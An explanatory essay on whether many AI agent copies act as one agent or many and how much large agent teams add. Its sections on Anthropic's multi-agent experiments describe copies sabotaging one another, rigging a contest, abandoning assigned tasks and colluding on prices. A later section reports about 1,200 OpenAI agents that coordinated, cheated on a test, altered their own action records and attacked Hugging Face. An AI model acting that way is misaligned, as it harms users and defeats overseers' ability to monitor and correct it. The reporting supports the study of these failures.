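If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that gets its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what citizens think. Companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. People might remain comfortable but have less and less say in decisions. In a worse outcome, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

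Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Drexler about how much firms lose by keeping people in charge. They expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't, so even managers who want to keep control may give it up. Both views could be right about different decisions. A firm might lose nothing by having a person choose its five-year strategy, but a great deal by having a person approve every order.

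However, people own the AIs, at least at first. A retired person who lives on dividends earns no wages but still influences what shops sell. Automation alone would therefore move power from workers to owners. That could be very bad for most people, but humanity would lose control only if owners also let AI decide how to spend and invest, or if AI systems controlled property of their own. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen, and note that people already leave some choices to recommendation and trading programs. Owners could try to take those decisions back, but any firm that did so alone might lose business to its rivals.

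The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for some essential work, those people could strike, and governments would have a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Epoch's trials suggest that firms still need people, but rapid improvement in AI could remove that protection before voters or governments realised how much they had relied on it.

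## Whether many copies act as one agent or as many

People who argue about whether a thousand copies of a model are one AI often mean different things by "one". The copies might have the same weights, pursue the same goals, make the same errors or coordinate their actions. Each of these can be true when the other three are false:

- Two copies of a model negotiate over a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller. They have the same weights, but their goals conflict and neither helps the other. Only the buyer's copy has read the report on the roof, so they also misjudge different things.
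- Two agents built on different companies' models both look for a malaria vaccine, unaware of each other. They have the same goal but try different methods and run into different dead ends.
- Several companies' models sit the same law exam separately and choose the same tempting wrong answer.
- The pricing agents of two rival shops, built by different developers, keep their prices in step. Each wants only its own shop's profit, and they make different mistakes about what customers will buy.

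Real systems usually fall in between. The agents that Kozobarich followed in AI Village share a goal and a group chat but have different weights. Which sense matters depends on the problem. Whether ten copies' agreement is good evidence depends on how much their errors overlap, while the risk of a takeover depends on their goals and ability to coordinate.

### How many opinions a thousand copies provide

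Suppose 1,000 copies each judge whether a plan is safe. If they tend to be wrong about the same plans, their verdicts provide less evidence than 1,000 independent opinions would. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if one copy being wrong makes another no more or less likely to be wrong, and 1 if the copies are always wrong together. For example, if each copy is wrong 10% of the time and r is 0.2, then when one copy is wrong, any other has a 28% chance of being wrong too.

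With n copies, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this for copies that are all equally accurate and equally correlated:

1. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the variance of its errors is p(1 − p).
2. The errors of any two copies vary together, with a covariance of r × p(1 − p).
3. The variance of the average of n copies is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². This comes to p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.
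4. The average of m independent copies would have a variance of p(1 − p) / m. The two are equal when m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,000 copies with a correlation r of 0.2, the formula gives an effective number of 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Adding more copies would hardly raise this number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is five here.

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
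| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.05 therefore provide more independent opinions than 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.2. But the formula applies only to opinions on the same question, and the 1,000 copies can still write 1,000 different programs.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives an extreme example from finance, where three trading signals from language models had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one signal alone, whereas it would have been right 64.9% of the time if the signals had been independent. Correlation made the vote less accurate because each signal was right more often than wrong, but it makes a vote more accurate when the voters are usually wrong.

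### Different models make similar mistakes

A team could try to reduce the correlation by using models from several companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters.

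All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent models would rarely all have been wrong on even one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had been independent, with the same error rates, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, about one verdict in 11 was wrong.

People make correlated mistakes too. On the same measure, human annotators came out at 4.0 to 5.8 voters across three sets of questions, and the models at 2.2 to 2.5. However, this comparison favours people because the most common human answer counts as correct, so they can never all be wrong together.

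Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a much larger panel, of 32 models, did no better, providing only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. But the number depends on what the panel is for. The same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people for estimating how human opinion divides, and between 4.2 and 6.5 by a measure of how varied its errors were.

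Choosing models for their differences helped more. Li and colleagues started with small panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members with individually weaker models. This made the panels' errors 25 to 56% more varied by the same measure and raised accuracy slightly. Some of the strongest models had added almost nothing because they duplicated one another.

A panel of models may also vote for the wrong answer when some of its members have the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. On a typical question, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

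Better models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

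Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of two-option questions. The measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if the two models actually agree on 91%, they score 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with other developers' models in its group. The more accurate models had more similar errors. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, which matters when people use AI to check AI.

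Some of this trend may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are marked as sharing an error, and such questions make up more of the recorded errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions had little effect on the trend, but this doesn't rule out faulty answer keys. These studies also used short questions, and errors may be less correlated among agents that have spent a week on different parts of a project.

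### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Models may give similar answers even to open-ended questions, which have no wrong answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The researchers used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were. Unrelated answers score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

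Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will score fairly high on similarity even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the effect didn't disappear. But neither study collected comparable answers from people, so we can't say whether models are unusually repetitive.

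When the critics repeated the time experiment, a river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models made by three companies. That is a lot of agreement, but the models also produced many rarer ideas, including sculptors and pickpockets, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. A team that wants different ideas from its copies may therefore be able to get some by giving them different instructions.

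### What copies did when Anthropic put them together

These studies compared answers that models gave separately. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic let copies of its Claude models interact, and they often made the same choice even when they had many options. In one test, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

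This similarity caused trouble when resources were limited. Agents that shared a queue for computing jobs flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the agents all chose to betray at once, which lowered their total reward. A single agent controlling every player would have cooperated, so the copies did not act as one agent even though they thought alike.

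A group that acts as one agent should also pool what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had information the others lacked, and this information decisively favoured the better option. An agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Human groups make the same mistake, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

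Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Teams of older models proposed hundreds of changes to the code, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of its work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

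The teams did better at finding security flaws, which each agent can do without relying on the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search. The agents started out identical but specialised in different kinds of flaw and built their own tools. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately, with a smaller budget and a narrower area to search, found 21. Within that narrower area, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.

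In the clearest test of whether copies share goals, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some of those began with one copy shutting out the others.

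Having the same weights didn't make the copies loyal to one another. But they may not have realised at first that their opponents were copies, so we can't infer that copies would never take each other's side. The truces also had a downside for users, because in several runs the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. The copy that favoured Rust had looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win.

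Other copies cooperated when people wanted them to compete. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, and each was told to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, sellers normally undercut each other until prices are close to cost. When the agents had a private channel to communicate, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

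The sellers coordinated closely without a common goal, because each gained from high prices. Rival human sellers also collude this way, so collusion is weak evidence that copies form one agent. But copies may find it easier, since each can estimate how a rival copy will respond to a price by working out what it would do itself.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately organised themselves, and 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Observers agree on the broad facts but disagree about what kind of thing the agents had become.

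Patel (2026), in *The rise and fall of agent civilizations*, compared the agents to whole societies. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accused Patel of anthropomorphising them. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* reports this criticism and agrees with it, objecting to phrases such as "giddy with excitement". Someone who reads that agents were giddy may assume they also had loyalties and fears, and make bad predictions as a result.

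The word "civilisation" has a similar problem. Civilisations last for generations and have members with many different purposes. The agents were all trying to score well on a test, which makes them more like a class of students who cheat together. But Patel's comparison highlights that the agents had organised themselves, which could be easy to miss in a list of each agent's actions.

In a 1986 book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think, and that intelligence comes from how they combine. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy (2026) starts from this idea in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*. He adds the example of termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high, and asks whether the agents together did something that none could have done alone.

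He says explicitly that he isn't equating the agents with Minsky's theory, and the two differ greatly. A single termite can't design a nest, but each of these agents ran on one of the most capable models in the world. To find out whether the group could do something a single agent couldn't, researchers would have to give one agent as much time and computing power as all 1,200 had combined.

Ananthaswamy also describes a 2025 result by researchers in Canada and Germany, who showed that a group of simple agents following simple rules can be mathematically equivalent to one large agent that acts in many places at once. "One agent" and "many agents" then both correctly describe the same system, and we can use whichever makes prediction easier.

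*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* argues that the main failure was in ordinary engineering. Agents should not be able to change the records of their own actions, and OpenAI should have monitored network traffic more closely. On this view, we can work out how to stop the agents without knowing whether they were a society.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for the AI testing organisation METR, thinks security alone is a "losing battle". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports her argument that agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for new weaknesses. She also notes that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned to the system that would score them.

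These explanations are compatible. Weak security explains how the agents were able to do it, but not why so many of them tried. If they tried because training had given them all the same tendency to cheat on tests, then each new copy will have that tendency too. Better security still helps, because it can stop an agent whatever its motive.

### One copy that argues with itself

A single copy can also behave like a group. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas based part of their case for social intelligence on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of the three worked on. It examined reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

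The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. Another AI looked for signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as questions followed by answers and shifts of viewpoint. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift viewpoint, after allowing for the length of its reasoning. On a chemistry problem, the judging AI identified five voices, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

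An AI used to identify different voices in a text might find them even where there is only one, so the researchers tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers. It was worse at identifying who said what, attributing 82% of the words correctly with two speakers and 69% with four.

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning by altering a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it was running. Strengthening an internal signal linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the signal lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The stronger signal also made the model check its work more often, but the researchers estimated that checking and similar habits, such as setting subgoals, explained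 less than a quarter of the gain. In a separate experiment, they rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, and the models started questioning themselves. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

This is good evidence that back-and-forth reasoning helps, but much weaker evidence that the model contains several agents, since a single person can argue with themselves. The voices also share the same weights, so a debate between them may not expose a mistake they all make.

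The voices do have one advantage over separate copies. They all work from the same text, so when one mentions a fact, the others can use it. Anthropic's groups of four failed because each member had information that the others lacked, while an agent with all of it was almost always right. For today's models, then, whether copies act as one agent or many depends heavily on what each copy can read. Copies with identical weights can work much like one agent if they pass on everything relevant, but they can end up working against each other if they don't.

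## How much more a thousand agents can do than one

A thousand agents can improve on one in two ways. They may finish a job sooner than one agent would, or solve a problem that one agent never would. People reporting on very large teams tend to confuse these advantages, but a team can easily have the first without the second.

### Finishing sooner

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job they can share. Suppose one agent needs a day for a job, and a share s of that day goes on serial steps, which have to wait for earlier work. A team of N agents still spends s days on the serial steps. If it divides everything else perfectly, the rest takes (1 − s)/N days. The team is therefore faster than one agent by a factor of

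speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

which engineers call Amdahl's law. If 5% of the work is serial, 1,000 agents are 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20, times as fast as one. A million agents would barely improve on that, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/s.

| Serial share of the work | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
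| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 5% row has the same numbers as the earlier table of independent opinions for copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.05, because the two formulas have the same form. Multiplying the top and bottom of Amdahl's law by N gives N / (1 + (N − 1)s), which is the earlier formula with the serial share, s, in place of the correlation.

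Amdahl's law assumes that the serial part of the work stays the same size as the team grows, but often it grows too. If a lead agent spends three minutes writing each helper's brief, 999 briefs take about 50 hours. The lead can appoint deputies to write some of the briefs, but then somebody has to keep the deputies consistent with one another.

A large team can even be slower than a small one. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives a precedent from the 1990s, when engineers put 16, 32 or 64 processors into one server with shared memory. The servers' output rose, peaked and then fell sharply as the engineers added processors, which Amdahl's law can't explain. A later formula by Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, adds a cost for every pair of workers that have to stay in step:

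speed-up = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a corresponds to the serial share, and b is the delay that each pair of agents adds. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 1,000 agents form 499,500. With invented values of 0.05 for a and 0.0001 for b, 10 agents are 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents are 14.4 times as fast, and 1,000 agents are 6.6 times as fast, slightly slower than 10.

### Many attempts at one problem

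Agents don't have to divide a problem. Each one can try to solve all of it, and the team succeeds if anybody does. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have a 10% chance of producing at least one solution, 1,000 have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. If p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many agents try.

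The formula applies only if somebody can recognise a correct answer. If one of 1,000 attempts is right and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, the team will end up with about ten wrong answers alongside the right one. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because a computer can check a fully written-out proof, whereas nobody has a comparable test for a business strategy.

The attempts also have to be independent, but copies of a model tend to fail on the same cases. If p is 0.002 for half of a set of problems and 0 for the other half, the average is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts at each will solve only 43% of the problems instead of 63%.

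One agent could make the 1,000 attempts one after another. If each took a day, it would need nearly three years, so the team's advantage here too is partly speed, which is important if nobody would have waited that long. A team can do something different in kind only if its members build on each other's partial results, catch each other's mistakes, or together handle more material than one agent can keep track of.

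### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Two projects at Anthropic come close to testing what extra agents add. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which took 129 pages. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, with every small step spelled out, so that a computer can check it.

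In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete formalization of the theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records how statements depend on one another, so that agents can look up which ones are ready to prove. Adding more agents to the failed attempts would probably have made the confusion worse.

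The agents divided the labour and also checked one another's work. According to the day-by-day record in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before another tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent abandoned its planned route after another pointed out a mistake. Without such checks, an agent could have spent days trying to prove something false.

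In November, Martin and colleagues reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. If "dozens" means 50, the second team had 20 times as many agents and was about nine times as fast. That looks like a very good return, but the two runs differed in several other ways:

- The first team used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the second used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.
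- The second team worked without Prove2Me and coordinated through an ordinary shared database. Each agent also had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine kept running out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents.
- The second team started with a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, the definitions they needed, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved.

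The amount of text the agents wrote gives a rough idea of how much these differences mattered. The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens in 264 hours, or 23 million an hour. The second wrote a third as many, at about 70 million an hour. So the larger team wrote only about three times as fast, and the rest of the ninefold gain came from finishing with a third as much text. The head start and the newer model probably explain much of that reduction. Text is a crude measure of work, since agents also read, plan and wait for Lean to check files, but it suggests that going from 50 to 1,000 agents made the work much less than nine times faster.

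A cleaner experiment would give two teams, one of 50 copies of a model and one of 1,000, the same tools and the same 47 lemmas. Even that would mostly measure speed, because both teams would have Wiles's proof to follow.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI gave a much larger team a problem that nobody had solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they got there:

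1. On September 1, researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.
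3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution.
4. The researchers encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.
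5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would supply 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The true figure is lower because many agents joined late. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did a lot of work between messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

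The 10,000 agents may not fully explain the proof, because the model was also new. OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and The Rundown AI notes that no controlled comparison shows how large the difference is. The proof alone can't show how much each contributed, because in the formula for repeated attempts, when p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore has about the same effect as ten times as many agents. The exception is a problem that the older model could never solve, no matter how many copies were run.

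The Euler result is the best clue that the model mattered a lot. It took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes, and still surprised the researchers. The solution then helped the larger group of 10,000 agents, so part of that group's achievement came from the earlier group of 100.

People contributed too. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, recounts their breakthrough in mid-August and Buckmaster's later dispute with OpenAI. They solved another version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI acknowledges that they solved it first. A rumour about their work prompted OpenAI to start. The company says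 its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was published, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Researchers could separate the effects by giving 10,000 copies of Astra the same prompts, and by letting 100 copies of the newer model work for about a year, which would supply the same 880,000 agent-hours. If the small team succeeded, the larger group had mainly saved time. If it failed, that would suggest that the variety of approaches in a large group had a benefit beyond saving time.

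### Controlled comparisons

Researchers have run experiments of this sort on much smaller problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the designs had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so each member of a team could do less work than the agent working alone. The teams were organised as follows:

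- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their results without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator handed out work and checked what came back.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the problem with each other in rounds.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let members exchange some messages directly.

The results varied widely by task. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so an improvement from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +81%.

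| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Every kind of team also did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software bugs. On a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did 19% worse.

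The Minecraft task shows how a team can waste its budget. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes one instant lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between them used tokens that a single agent could have spent on planning. In financial analysis, by contrast, a single agent went through news and company filings one after another and didn't look widely enough, while a team could study different aspects of a company at the same time.

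Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents usually stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's cases, because there is less left to gain while the overhead of coordination remains. On the office tasks, though, a decentralised team still gained a little. In the journal version, *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (2026), they call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the validation cases, all of which were software and command-line tasks.

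They estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not how many more tasks the teams fail. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. A coordinator that checks the work still helps, but by much less than the larger figures suggest.

These results don't contradict the mathematical projects. The study compared giving a fixed total budget to one agent with dividing it among several, whereas OpenAI gave its 10,000 agents vastly more computing power than anyone would normally give to one. The study's models are also more than a year old. Better models will push more tasks above the threshold, which should make teams less useful for those tasks. But Xin Liu, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat that teams should keep helping with work that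 divides naturally (*Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*).

Newer experiments that vary team size also find that the best size can be small. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens as the team grew, so doubling the team more than doubled total token use. That raises the cost, but a company in a hurry might still pay for more agents. NTT Research found a decline in performance itself. *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* tested groups of 4 to 128 agents on one artificial task, and results improved up to 16 agents and then got worse. *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (destinationCRM, 2026) explains that larger groups could split into camps that read the same evidence differently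 and never agreed.

Good ideas can also get lost when a team combines its members' work. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that blending several models' answers lost roughly three-quarters of the good ideas that only one model had contributed. Anthropic's groups of four failed in a similar way. A proof checker reduces the problem, because one agent's correct proof still passes when the other agents disagree.

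The best team size depends largely on how many separate pieces the work has and how easy each one is to check. The first Fermat proof had about 29,500 theorems, enough to give each of 1,000 agents about 30. A small web application may have only eight parts worth working on separately, and agents that have to agree on one answer gain nothing from dividing the work.

### Naam's case that teams add speed more than intelligence

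The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents are very useful for finishing sooner but much less useful for solving harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink quickly as teams grow, and may stop. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume far larger gains, and the gap between the assumed and measured gains becomes enormous if we extrapolate both to a billion agents. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless they become much better at dividing the work.

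Naam also points to OpenAI's research staff, where the average researcher's token use rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each one ran rose by only 60%. This isn't a direct test of teams of agents. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments or writing code for other purposes.

The formula for repeated attempts supports a moderate version of his argument. If each attempt is ten times less likely to solve a problem, a team needs ten times as many agents for the same chance of success. A thousand agents can therefore solve problems on which each attempt is about 1,000 times less likely to succeed than on those one agent can solve, and a million agents add only another factor of 1,000. These returns shrink steadily, but they stop only when a single attempt has no chance of success.

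It is hard to know when p is zero. A model that has failed a problem 1,000 times could still have a one in 10,000 chance of solving it on each attempt, and people will usually give up before they find out. The distinction between speed and intelligence also becomes less useful at very large scales. If one agent would need 100 years to solve a problem, a team that solves it in four days can do something that, in most practical cases, the single agent can't.

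Naam admits that he has less experimental evidence than he would like and that the returns may change. Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion is risky even when the first part is well measured. The blogger Noah Smith, who introduced the essay on his site, is unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. That improvement is a good reason to doubt that the limits of teams will stall progress, but it doesn't address Naam's narrower claim about teams. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related question of how much research effort anyone can use at once, which affects takeoff.

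Another reason for caution is that developers built many of the earlier teams by writing instructions for models that had learned to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this would change. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot has since trained a coordinating agent to start helpers and divide work among them. The training changed only the coordinator. The headline gain was that the team responded 4.5 times faster, which is the kind of improvement Naam expects. It would be evidence against his view if a trained team regularly solved problems that one copy of the same model couldn't solve with the same total budget and unlimited time.

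## What the analogies imply for the speed of AI progress

AI companies already use agents to help build the next generation of AI. If those agents produce a better model, copies of it can do the research even better, so progress might keep speeding up. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how far this could go.

### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky thought one AI project could leave the rest of the world far behind. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing that does the improving, whereas a company that buys better tools still has staff with the same brains. He compared this self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. Such a reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, but keeps growing until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. A modest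 discovery might take an AI past a similar threshold, and rivals might have no time to copy it.

Hanson looked at the two great accelerations in economic history, the arrival of farming and of industry. Both made growth much faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because other people copied, bought or reinvented each advance. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with many groups trading parts and knowledge. He still thought growth could be fast. In an article that year, he suggested that the world economy, which was doubling about every 15 years, might one day double in weeks or months. The two men disagreed mainly about whether one project could capture the growth.

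So far, Hanson has been right about who builds leading AI. Large companies with enormous budgets build it, and several of them are close in capability. GPT-6 Astra was only two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index. Methods have also spread between companies. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its rivals built on it.

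Yudkowsky predicted how the systems would work more accurately than Hanson did. Hanson admired Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and he expected AI to need a huge stock of such content. Language models do need a huge amount of knowledge, but they get it through one general learning method, without anyone having to build separate modules for law and chemistry.

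None of this settles the main question, because people were still doing most of the AI research while it happened.

### More researchers, harder ideas

Economists usually describe research with a formula like this:

pace of progress = c × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the current level of the technology, and c is a constant that makes the units fit. The pace is the percentage by which A grows each year. The exponent λ is normally below one, so doubling research effort less than doubles the pace. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

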